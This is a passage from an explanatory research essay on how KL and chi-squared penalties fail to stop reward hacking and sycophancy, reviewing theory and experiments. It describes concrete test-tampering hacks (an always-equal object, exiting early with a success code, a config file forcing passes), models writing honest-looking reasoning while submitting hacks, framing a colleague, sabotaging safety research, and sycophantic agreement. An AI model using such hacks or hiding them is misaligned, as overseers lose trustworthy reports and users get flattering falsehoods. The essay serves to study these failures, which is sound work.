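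In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a sharper worst-case guarantee than the earlier one, which they consider weak. They fix the true reward's correlation with the proxy and its mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, then calculate the least true reward a policy could earn under any reward function consistent with these values. In the first coding example, this bound gives a gain of exactly 0.41. They also trained policies to maximize the worst-case reward, and these did better on that measure than policies trained with the earlier method in all five environments tested.

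In the formula, the reference's mean true reward is a constant, M, added at the end. It shifts the result equally for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Sharper mathematics can therefore close the gap between the guaranteed and the actual gain, but that gain is still added to whatever mean true reward the reference achieves.

### The cost in useful learning

Any penalty on rare behavior also holds back good responses that the reference seldom gives. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, under a KL penalty, the optimal policy's gain in reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between it and the reference. At a given β, a larger gain therefore means a larger departure from the reference, whether the reward comes from honest work or from exploits. In *iADD* (2026), a paper on training image generators, adding a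 KL penalty reduced reward exploitation, but the penalized version did not match the performance of the paper's own method without a penalty.

A stricter divergence doesn't necessarily offer a better trade-off between honest repairs and exploits. With a penalty of λ times the chi-squared divergence on each prompt, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the optimum raises a success probability of p to p + p(1 − p)/(2λ), or to 1 if this sum exceeds 1. This follows from setting the derivative of the objective to zero. For a fair comparison of the two penalties, we set λ to about 0.010 and β to about 0.22, so that honest repairs rise from 1% to 50% under each on a task with no exploits. The table shows what the same settings do on tasks where only an exploit earns the reward.

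| Reference's exploit probability | Optimum with chi-squared penalty | Optimum with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 100% | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

For the same amount of useful learning, a chi-squared penalty roughly halves the rate of exploits compared with KL when the exploits are rarer than honest successes. When exploits are more common, chi-squared protects less than KL. This calculation assumes ideal optima in a very simple case, but it suggests that the choice of divergence matters less than how common exploits are relative to honest successes under the reference policy.

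Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) make the strongest theoretical argument for the chi-squared penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They show that when a policy is trained on a fixed set of human comparisons between the reference's responses, KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting to errors in the estimated reward. Their alternative changes one line of direct preference optimization and guarantees that the trained policy will be nearly as good as any other policy that the data cover well.

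The number of comparisons required grows with a coverage coefficient, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of that other policy from the reference. If a policy always does what the reference does once in a hundred attempts, the coefficient is at least 100. For a one-in-a-million behavior, it is at least a million. The guarantee therefore offers little for good behavior that the reference almost never shows. It also covers only errors that more data would correct, which excludes a verifier that accepts deleted tests no matter how many samples it checks.

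Experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they penalized only the choice of actions, the best results with chi-squared and KL were close in all five settings (16.94 and 16.81 in RLHF, for example). Extending the penalty to the situations a policy reaches made a larger difference. In the insulin setting, chi-squared on situations and actions together scored −47.6 thousand, compared with −73.4 thousand for KL on actions and −43.4 thousand for training on the true reward. A strict penalty therefore need not prevent useful learning, though in the pandemic setting it largely did: the base policy scored −12.26 and training on the true reward scored −2.65, but the best of the six penalties reached only −10.24, about a fifth of the available improvement.

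## Why would a model trained to imitate people give exploits any probability?

A penalty gives less protection when the reference policy is more likely to produce exploits. The reference policy learned mostly by imitating text that people wrote. Few programmers delete a failing test to make a program look correct, but the training data contain both cheating and descriptions of cheating, so the probability of exploits is often not negligible. Cleaning the data would not fully solve the problem. Even a model that imitates perfectly honest people has to assign probabilities in situations its data do not cover, and the data give it no basis there for ruling out simple actions that those people would never take.

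### Cheating in the examples

Developers often have a stronger model write the examples for SFT and keep only the attempts that pass the tests. This filter keeps attempts that pass by deleting a test along with those that repair the program. It also discards failures, which makes cheating a larger share of what remains. Suppose the stronger model repairs the program in 30% of its attempts, tampers with the tests in 1%, and fails in the rest. Tampering then makes up 3.2% of the examples kept, and a model that imitated them perfectly would tamper about three times as often as the stronger model. On harder tasks, where the stronger model repairs 2% and tampers in 1%, a third of the kept examples are tampering.

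OpenAI's o4-mini wrote examples for *Countdown-Code* (2026), and about 1.2% of those that passed an outcome filter were hacks. Some developers now check for hacks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a project to train agents that work at the command line, warns that hacking can contaminate SFT data. Its developers remove leaked solutions from each task before collecting examples. They then use rules and language-model judges to examine the commands, tool outputs and submitted solutions, and drop every confirmed hack. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes rerunning the tests of coding tasks eight times to catch unstable rewards, and examining agents' patches and logs for evidence of how they earned their rewards. Audits like these can only remove hacks that a rule or a judge recognizes, so SFT still trains the model on any that remain.

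### Documents that only describe cheating

Removing every demonstration would still leave a lot of text about cheating. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, combines eleven public datasets totaling 92,761 rows. Not every row is a hack, but some are transcripts in which a model rewrites the test file.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether descriptions of reward hacking are enough to induce it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which it always hacks its reward when it can and one in which it never does. Neither set shows a hack being carried out. They then continued training pretrained models on one set or the other and measured the models' behavior.

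On a broad collection of tasks that invited subtle hacks, such as exaggerating in a product review, the first set of documents raised the largest model's hacking rate from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second set lowered it to 3.5%. Test tampering was much rarer. After a short round of RL that rewarded only correct formatting, an Anthropic Haiku model trained on the pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of coding attempts, compared with 0.02% for a model that had seen neither set. At the higher rate, a policy that always makes such an attempt must diverge from the reference by at least 7.0 nats, down from 8.5. This is a modest reduction, though it came from documents that contained no example to copy.

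More realistic post-training brought the overwriting rate back to zero or within measurement error of it. But in a further experiment, SFT hid a difference between models that RL later brought out. Hu and colleagues used SFT to make reward-seeking reasoning very rare in all their models, then ran RL in a toy environment that also rewarded hacks. Hacking rose in every model, but those trained earlier on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about maximizing reward far more often than the others. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they used far more text about reward hacking than an ordinary corpus would contain.

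Related evidence comes from full pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behavior, and post-training reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers measured misalignment in general, not reward hacking specifically.

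### From documents to learned exploits

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic ran RL on models that had read about specific hacks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the pipeline, which they reproduced with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. A pretrained model trains on synthetic documents describing hacks, goes through a short stage of supervised training, and then does RL on coding tasks in which those hacks work. There are three:

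- returning an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison in the tests succeeds;
- ending the program with a success code before the tests check anything;
- adding a configuration file that makes the test framework report a pass.

The Anthropic models learned to use the hacks. The paper is best known for its finding that, after learning to hack, they also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging safety research.

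Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 documents. Before RL, the trained models named the three hacks in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. When given coding problems with no hint about the hacks, the trained models used them extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

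That low rate was enough for RL to amplify in some cases. With no hints in the prompt and no KL penalty, both Olmo models reliably learned to hack, and both GPT-OSS models failed to. The researchers had chosen problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, so honest attempts rarely succeeded. They also had to encourage exploration, partly by sampling more attempts per problem, which raises the chance of drawing a rare hack. The documents were the only text in their training stage, so the result shows what concentrated exposure can do but is weak evidence about the effect of a few stray articles in a web crawl.

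In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a second open version with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as an acceptable way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. For RL, they used 103 problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on the documents learned to hack sooner and more reliably, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. However, the prompts also described the hacks, and runs that learned to hack reached a rate of nearly 100% with or without the documents. The documents therefore affected whether and how quickly a run found the exploit, but made little difference to the final rate in runs that found it, as one would expect when only exploits earn the reward.

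Golechha and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, with its coefficient β set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02, in runs where the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack for most of these values. In a wider set of runs on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, lower coefficients led to hacking more consistently. Even at β = 0.02, the penalty for a behavior that the reference shows once in a thousand attempts is only about 0.14, so these runs did not test a strong penalty.

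The penalty had an unexpected effect on the models' written reasoning. At β = 0.02, the Olmo models often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. Without a penalty, they were more likely to mention the hack. A plausible explanation is that the reference writes honest-looking reasoning, so a model incurs no penalty for keeping a long passage of it, and the hack departs from the reference only briefly. The researchers compared only a few runs and do not claim to have established the cause. If the effect holds up, a penalty could make an exploit harder for people to notice without making it less common.

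The hacking that MacDiarmid et al. reported, which matters more here, was much easier to reproduce than the wider misalignment. Golechha et al. found severe cases of misalignment, including one model that framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one scenario, but no consistently high rates across their evaluations.

### A close imitator of an honest person

Suppose developers could remove all of this material and train the reference only on the work of people who never cheat. The reference would then be an imitation of those people's policy, τ (for "trusted"). Cohen and colleagues argue that regularizing toward an imitation of τ can be much less safe than regularizing toward τ itself.

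Part of the reason is the direction of the divergence that training an imitator π₀ makes small, KL(τ ‖ π₀). This divergence averages over what the trusted people do, so it is large if the imitator gives low probability to something they often do, but it barely increases if the imitator leaves a little probability on things they never do. The penalty in RL then keeps KL(π ‖ π₀) small. But the developers want the trained policy π to stay close to the people, which means a small KL(π ‖ τ). Because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, KL(π ‖ τ) can be infinite even when the other two divergences are tiny.

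A model can imitate a trusted policy closely and still sometimes tamper when the trusted policy never would. Suppose the trusted policy τ is a coin that always lands tails, and the imitator π₀ is a coin that lands heads once in 200 flips, where heads stands for tampering. KL(τ ‖ π₀) is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. If the trained policy π is identical to the imitator, KL(π ‖ π₀) is exactly zero. But π then sometimes lands heads, which τ never does, so KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite. Proposition 1 in the paper gives this construction for any upper limit on KL(τ ‖ π₀) and KL(π ‖ π₀), however small.

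RL need not leave the coin unchanged. With a budget of 1 nat, it could raise the probability of heads from 0.5% to 30%.

More data would improve the imitator's coin, but the benefit, measured in nats, grows only with the logarithm of the number of flips. In the simplest Bayesian model, every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, and after n tails and no heads the probability of heads is 1/(n + 2). This calculation assumes that the next flip is like the earlier ones, but a situation that has never come up before has no earlier flips to count.

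### Theorem 1

To study new situations, Cohen and colleagues use an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the sequence of actions and observations. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. After each step, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the programs that predicted well. The imitator's prediction, ξ, is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

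The trusted people choose the first k actions, and a policy then acts until step m. A utility function U scores the whole history between 0 and 1. U serves as the proxy reward, so very high utility may be a bad sign. An event E is any condition on the history, and it is unprecedented if it has never held before. The history h runs up to the moment E first occurs, and V* is the best expected utility achievable from there, judged by ξ's predictions of the environment. The complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x.

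Theorem 1 then states that there is a constant d such that, for every U, every unprecedented E and every target v below V*, some policy π achieves an expected utility above v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))

with the divergence in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). In words, once something new and easy to describe has happened, a nearly optimal policy lies within a fixed divergence of the imitator, counted over the whole remaining lifetime. The length of that lifetime does not appear in the bound. Neither does the behavior of the trusted people, who might never have acted in this way. The last term is a technicality, and one can often choose v to keep it small.

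The proof constructs programs that change their behavior after E. For the coding model, E could be the first task whose tests are in some new language. One hypothesis about the engineers is a program that always repairs code honestly. Another runs the first program until E, then searches for a policy with a utility above v and follows it. The second program needs extra code to recognize E, compute U, search, and determine when to stop. These additions account for the terms of the bound, and their total length, Δ, is the same whatever the original program.

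The longer program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two make identical predictions until E occurs, so earlier data doesn't change this ratio. Every program in the mixture has a longer version like this, and together the longer versions hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E occurs. From then on, they all follow the utility-seeking policy. The imitator thus gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the utility-seeking policy gives it, and the average log ratio between the two is at most Δ bits.

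A policy can also imitate ξ exactly until E occurs. It has no divergence up to that point, so it can use its entire budget afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, roughly the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditionals. Even a program that short might lead to a large penalty. If all the terms came to 1,000 bits, the policy would be 693 nats from the imitator, and a budget of 10 nats would exclude it. With an ordinary penalty at β = 0.1, the agent would lose 69 units of reward. But the penalty applies only once, so an agent that earns reward over many thousands of steps could make up for it.

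The construction also works for simpler behavior than a full search. A program that switches to "always edit the test file" needs only the code for that rule and for recognizing E, so it may be much closer to the imitator. The theorem shows only that such policies exist within the budget, not that training finds one or that near-optimal utility is harmful. The researchers assume the harm on other grounds.

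### Why more data helps so slowly

The number of trusted actions, k, does not appear in the bound, so more data help only by including events that would otherwise be unprecedented. If the engineers have already worked in the new language and behaved honestly, the programs that switch at that point have predicted badly and lost their weight. Other switching programs remain, tied to events that haven't happened yet. As the simpler ones are ruled out, those left take longer to describe.

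By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come after step t eventually grows more slowly than any computable function of t that tends to infinity, including log t and log log t. The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived". Each is new when it occurs and is about as complex as the number T. However large t is, some later numbers have very short descriptions, as a billion and ten to the hundredth power do.

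The proposition places no limit on how long the wait will be, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The wait could last 10^100 steps, and an agent that runs for a year will never get that far. For a real system, it matters whether simple new events occur during its use, which is an empirical question. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Coding agents probably face a similar problem whenever a new tool or file format appears.

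### The silent teacher

Another experiment tested for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the Mixtral base model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for more positive replies. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

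Cohen and colleagues first used the standard per-token penalty, but could not find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and any penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. They switched to a hard limit on the total divergence in each episode. Three runs had a limit of 20 nats and four had a limit of 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

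With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher led to an empty line from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Shorter exchanges also left room for more exchanges, and so for more rewards. The agent used a large part of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model gave further empty lines a high probability because the transcript already contained several, so staying silent used very little of the budget. The agents with 10 nats used almost all of their budget in the same way, but managed to stay silent only some of the time.

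GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one from the less optimized policy:

| Less optimized vs. more optimized | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model vs. 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model vs. 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats vs. 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

(The percentages are for the less optimized policy.)

The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without raising the total divergence budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though a tighter per-token limit might be expected to keep behavior closer to the reference's. The limit had little restraining effect because most of the divergence comes from the early switch to empty replies.

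Cohen and colleagues argue that this shows the imitator gives silence more probability than real conversations do. A policy within 10 nats of the reference can always do something only if the reference does it at least once in about 22,000 attempts, and they think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. But the 10-nat agents were silent only part of the time, and such a policy can stay within that limit even if the behavior is much rarer under the reference. For the agents that were reliably silent, the corresponding threshold is one in 485 million. The argument also rests on a guess about the training data. That data may well include badly formatted transcripts with blank turns, in which case the imitator's silence came from the data.

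The experiment is stronger evidence for another part of the theory. RL found a simple, repetitive behavior, silence, that the base model rarely starts but readily continues, and made it the usual behavior with only a modest total KL divergence from the base model. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment did not test their claim that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions, and silence is not simple because it is optimal. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

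### Do neural networks behave like the ideal imitator?

Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone building systems that reason with increasing care. This is a reason for caution, but it does not establish how existing models behave. The theorem depends on an imitator that never rules out a program without evidence, and a neural network is not guaranteed to meet that condition. In an unfamiliar situation, it may give an exploit far more or far less probability than the ideal imitator would.

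There are some reasons to expect a resemblance. Pretraining minimizes the model's divergence from the process that generated the data, which is also the right objective from a Bayesian point of view. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but they add that we can't take this for granted. They also cite Jordi Grau-Moya and co-authors, who deliberately trained a network to acquire such a preference. That result shows that a network can have the preference, but not that language models pick it up from ordinary text.

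The replication by Golechha and colleagues suggests that these probabilities can be very small. Ending a program early takes one short line of code, yet without hints or special documents, their original models never did it or used either of the other hacks. If an ideal imitator gave a behavior a probability of 2^(−30), about one in a billion, a policy that always showed it would be only 21 nats away from the imitator. But an RL run that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never sample it. In the Mixtral experiment, the agent could find its exploit gradually, because a single silent turn was not too improbable and saved tokens for further rewards. So the theoretical result is most relevant to exploits that RL can reach in small rewarded steps, and to future optimizers that can search for a strategy without first sampling it by chance.

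In the abstract of their paper, published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues still call their formal results only "plausibly relevant in practice". They propose an imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, but nobody yet knows how to build one at the scale of a language model. For current models, the contaminated examples and documents are the better-supported explanation, because researchers have added them to training and seen exploits result.

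## What happens when the reference is already sycophantic?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user against the facts or sound judgment. If a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does, a sycophantic model answers yes. Unlike test tampering, sycophancy is often common in the models developers use as references, so a trained policy can be highly sycophantic without moving far from its reference.

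### Sycophancy before preference training

Evidence that sycophancy precedes preference training dates to 2022. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Ethan Perez and co-authors found that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed the tendency. A year later, Jerry Wei and co-authors found the same tendency in pretrained versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and instruction tuning made it stronger.

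Early results differed. In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of the Perez opinion tests on OpenAI's pretrained models. One of them, davinci, sided with the user 53.7% of the time; 50% would mean no tendency either way.

Mrinank Sharma and co-authors shifted attention to preference data in 2023. They found sycophancy in all the production assistants they tested, and both people and preference models often favored a well-written sycophantic response. Many later papers blamed preference training, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, point out that researchers had rarely compared its effect with that of earlier training stages. They made this comparison using three small open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage.

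They used three tests. The rebuttal test measures how often the model switches to a wrong answer after the user disputes a correct mathematical or medical one. The opinion test measures how often the model takes the user's side on a contested question, so 50% is neutral. The advice test measures how often the model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. All figures are percentages.

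| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
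| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The SFT model, which is the usual reference, was on average about as sycophantic as the final model. The largest increase after SFT came from the final RLVR stage of Olmo 3, which added 11.7 points on the opinion test.

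Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each training example activated it. SFT and preference examples scored similarly on average, but SFT used between 7 and 43 times as many examples. Within the preference data, the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so those data still favored agreement.

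This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Stronger models that had been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the SFT data. A reference that imitates their examples could therefore pick up sycophancy they learned from human approval, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace whether this happened.

### Two kinds of agreement

Studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviors. Yao and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model families, mostly versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B," every pretrained model shifted toward B. Each shifted more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. This ordering broadly held after post-training.

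The results differed when the model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models that could be tested this way mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model gave them up more often than its pretrained version, even at equal confidence. The change was already present after SFT. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT checkpoint gave up correct answers most often, and preference training then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at each stage.

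Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, or training paths that each lead to one released model, across 10 model families. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral story themselves, then compared how often the model dropped it after an objection and after a neutral remark. The neutral remark was a necessary control because models often dropped the verdict without any objection. Late in pretraining, one Olmo 3 checkpoint did so 46% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe no such control for their rebuttal test, so the high scores of their pretrained models may partly reflect unstable answers.

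With the control in place, models in most lineages still yielded to the user before post-training. Post-training raised or lowered the average, by a median of 11 percentage points for objections that stated an opposing opinion. This partly conflicts with Yao and colleagues' result for bare objections, but the two studies used different questions and different ways of fixing the first answer. Both sets of results imply that an SFT reference will usually be sycophantic to some degree.

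### What the penalty does to a common behavior

Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with it and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the reference's probability of agreeing. Shapira and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the exponential tilt, changes the probability of agreement by

P*(agree) − p = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is over responses drawn from the reference, r is the learned reward, and Z is the average of exp(r/β). Here β is the penalty coefficient, whereas their paper uses β for its inverse. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the reference's agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/β) than its other responses.

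Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the rest. The tilted probability of agreement is p · m₁/Z, where Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀. Subtracting p gives

P*(agree) − p = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the reference agrees half the time and zero when it always or never agrees. Shapira and colleagues infer that a reference confident in its knowledge leaves almost nothing to amplify. This holds for a weak tilt, but Z also depends on p, and a strong tilt can make a rare behavior common because it multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The table shows the agreement rate at the optimum for different values of this ratio.

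| Reference agrees | Ratio 2 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1/2 | Ratio 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 46% | 98% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 89% | 99.8% | 67% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.9% | 90% | 16% |

If the reference agrees 95% of the time, even a reward that strongly favors agreement can add only five percentage points. The larger problem, shown in the last two columns, is that agreement persists even when the reward favors correction. A ratio of 1/2 lowers agreement only to 90%, and a ratio of 1/100 still leaves it at 16%.

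The KL penalty is meant to keep the model from learning exploits, but here it helps preserve one the model already has. A policy that always agrees with the user can be only 0.05 nats from this reference, while one that always corrects the user must be at least 3.0 nats away. With β at 0.1, these distances reduce the reward by 0.005 and 0.3.

The change depends on p(1 − p) for each prompt separately, so a reference's average agreement rate is not enough to predict it. For example, a reference that agrees half the time on every prompt can change a great deal, but no tilt can change one that always agrees on half the prompts and never on the rest, even though both have the same average.

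Measurements of a different checkpoint may not reveal this pattern. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions a released model would yield on most. They started with the model's behavior after neutral remarks, then tested how much of the remaining prediction error they could remove by adding measurements from other checkpoints. For the two Olmo 3 7B models that had gone through SFT, adding measurements from the SFT checkpoint removed 89% and 53% of that error. Measurements from pretraining checkpoints removed at most 15%.

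### When a few answers score very high

The direction of the change can reverse as β falls. Under a strong penalty, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change is roughly p(1 − p)/β times the gap between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives the highest rewards increasing weight, and a few of them can outweigh the gap between the averages.

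Suppose the reference agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects them the other half, and every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 99 in 100 score 0, but one in 100 is so warm and persuasive that it scores 3. Agreement then scores 0.03 on average, far below correction.

| β | Agreement at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 2 | 39% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 99.5% |

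A developer who tested β = 2 and β = 1 would conclude that the reward reduces sycophancy. Best-of-N selection follows the same pattern. Choosing the best of 10 responses lowers agreement to 5%, because persuasive agreement rarely appears in so few responses, but choosing the best of 1,000 raises it to 99%.

The worked example in Shapira and colleagues' paper shows the opposite case. Agreement scores higher on average, but a few corrections score highest, so they come to dominate as the penalty weakens. Weaker regularization can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on whether corrections or agreeing responses get the highest scores.

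### From people's comparisons to a biased reward

The Bradley-Terry model, the usual method for turning people's comparisons into a reward, assumes that the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference between their rewards. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response can show how labelers trade agreement against correction. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing response, then average across pairs. If the assumption holds and data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones.

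For example, suppose labelers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair. The reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference agrees 20% of the time, this difference would raise the rate to 27% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the same mild preference among labelers would multiply the odds of agreeing by about 58 and raise the rate to 94%.

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because the average is over log-odds, not win rates. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower. Real choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which case the sign of the reward gap is certain only if the labelers' bias is large enough relative to the fitting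 error.

Labelers might favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person is likely to hold the belief in question.

### How often reward models favor agreement

To see whether such bias appears in practice, Shapira and colleagues took questions from a sycophancy benchmark by Sharma and co-authors, which draws on datasets such as TriviaQA (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate.

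They scored these responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons: a DeBERTa-v3 model with about 0.4 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, and the 7-billion-parameter Beaver. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score. This share was similar across the three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

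The different instructions may also have changed the responses' tone or length, and the researchers did not control for either. Some of the measured preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for encouraging prose.

They then tested whether the score gap predicted the effect of selection by applying best-of-N to new responses from a Llama 3 SFT model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the average score had favored agreement and fell on the others. They used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the responses, which makes the result less surprising, but the responses used for sorting came from other models.

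A version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. This is consistent with the theory, though one pair of checkpoints cannot show how often training increases sycophancy. Average sycophancy may not fall even when the reward favors correction on most prompts, because the outcome also depends on how often the reference agrees on each prompt and on the sizes of the reward gaps.

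### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. Their value is

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

when m₁ exceeds m₀, and zero otherwise. Subtracting λ divides m₁ by exp(λ/β), which makes it equal to m₀. The reward then no longer changes the odds of agreement, so agreement stays at the reference's rate. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference does, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. It leaves the relative odds among agreeing responses as they were, and likewise among corrections.

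To use this correction, developers need a detector that recognizes agreement even when a response only implies it. They also need to know that the user's belief is false, or the penalty would discourage agreement with true statements. And they have to estimate m₁ and m₀ at the β they intend to use, because λ depends on β. In the earlier example with a few very high scores, λ is zero at β = 1 but 0.62 at β = 0.3.

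Setting λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single value for all prompts. With that value, sycophancy stays at the reference's level only on average and can still rise on some prompts.

Neither version removes sycophancy already in the reference. If the reference agrees with false beliefs 80% of the time and the reward favors agreement, the corrected policy also agrees 80% of the time, because the goal is to prevent an increase while changing the rest of RLHF as little as possible. When the reward favors correcting false beliefs, λ is zero and agreement can fall, but only as far as the reward and the KL penalty allow.

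A larger λ would reduce agreement further. At β = 0.1, subtracting an extra 0.6 from the reward for agreeing would lower agreement from 80% to 1%. But developers must then choose the target rate themselves, because the reference no longer supplies it. A larger penalty also strengthens the incentive to exploit the detector's mistakes, such as by using phrasing that the detector classifies as neutral but the user takes as support.

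Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite work by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. That result supports penalizing agreement in general, but Papadatos and Freedman did not test whether the λ that Shapira and colleagues propose preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

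### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

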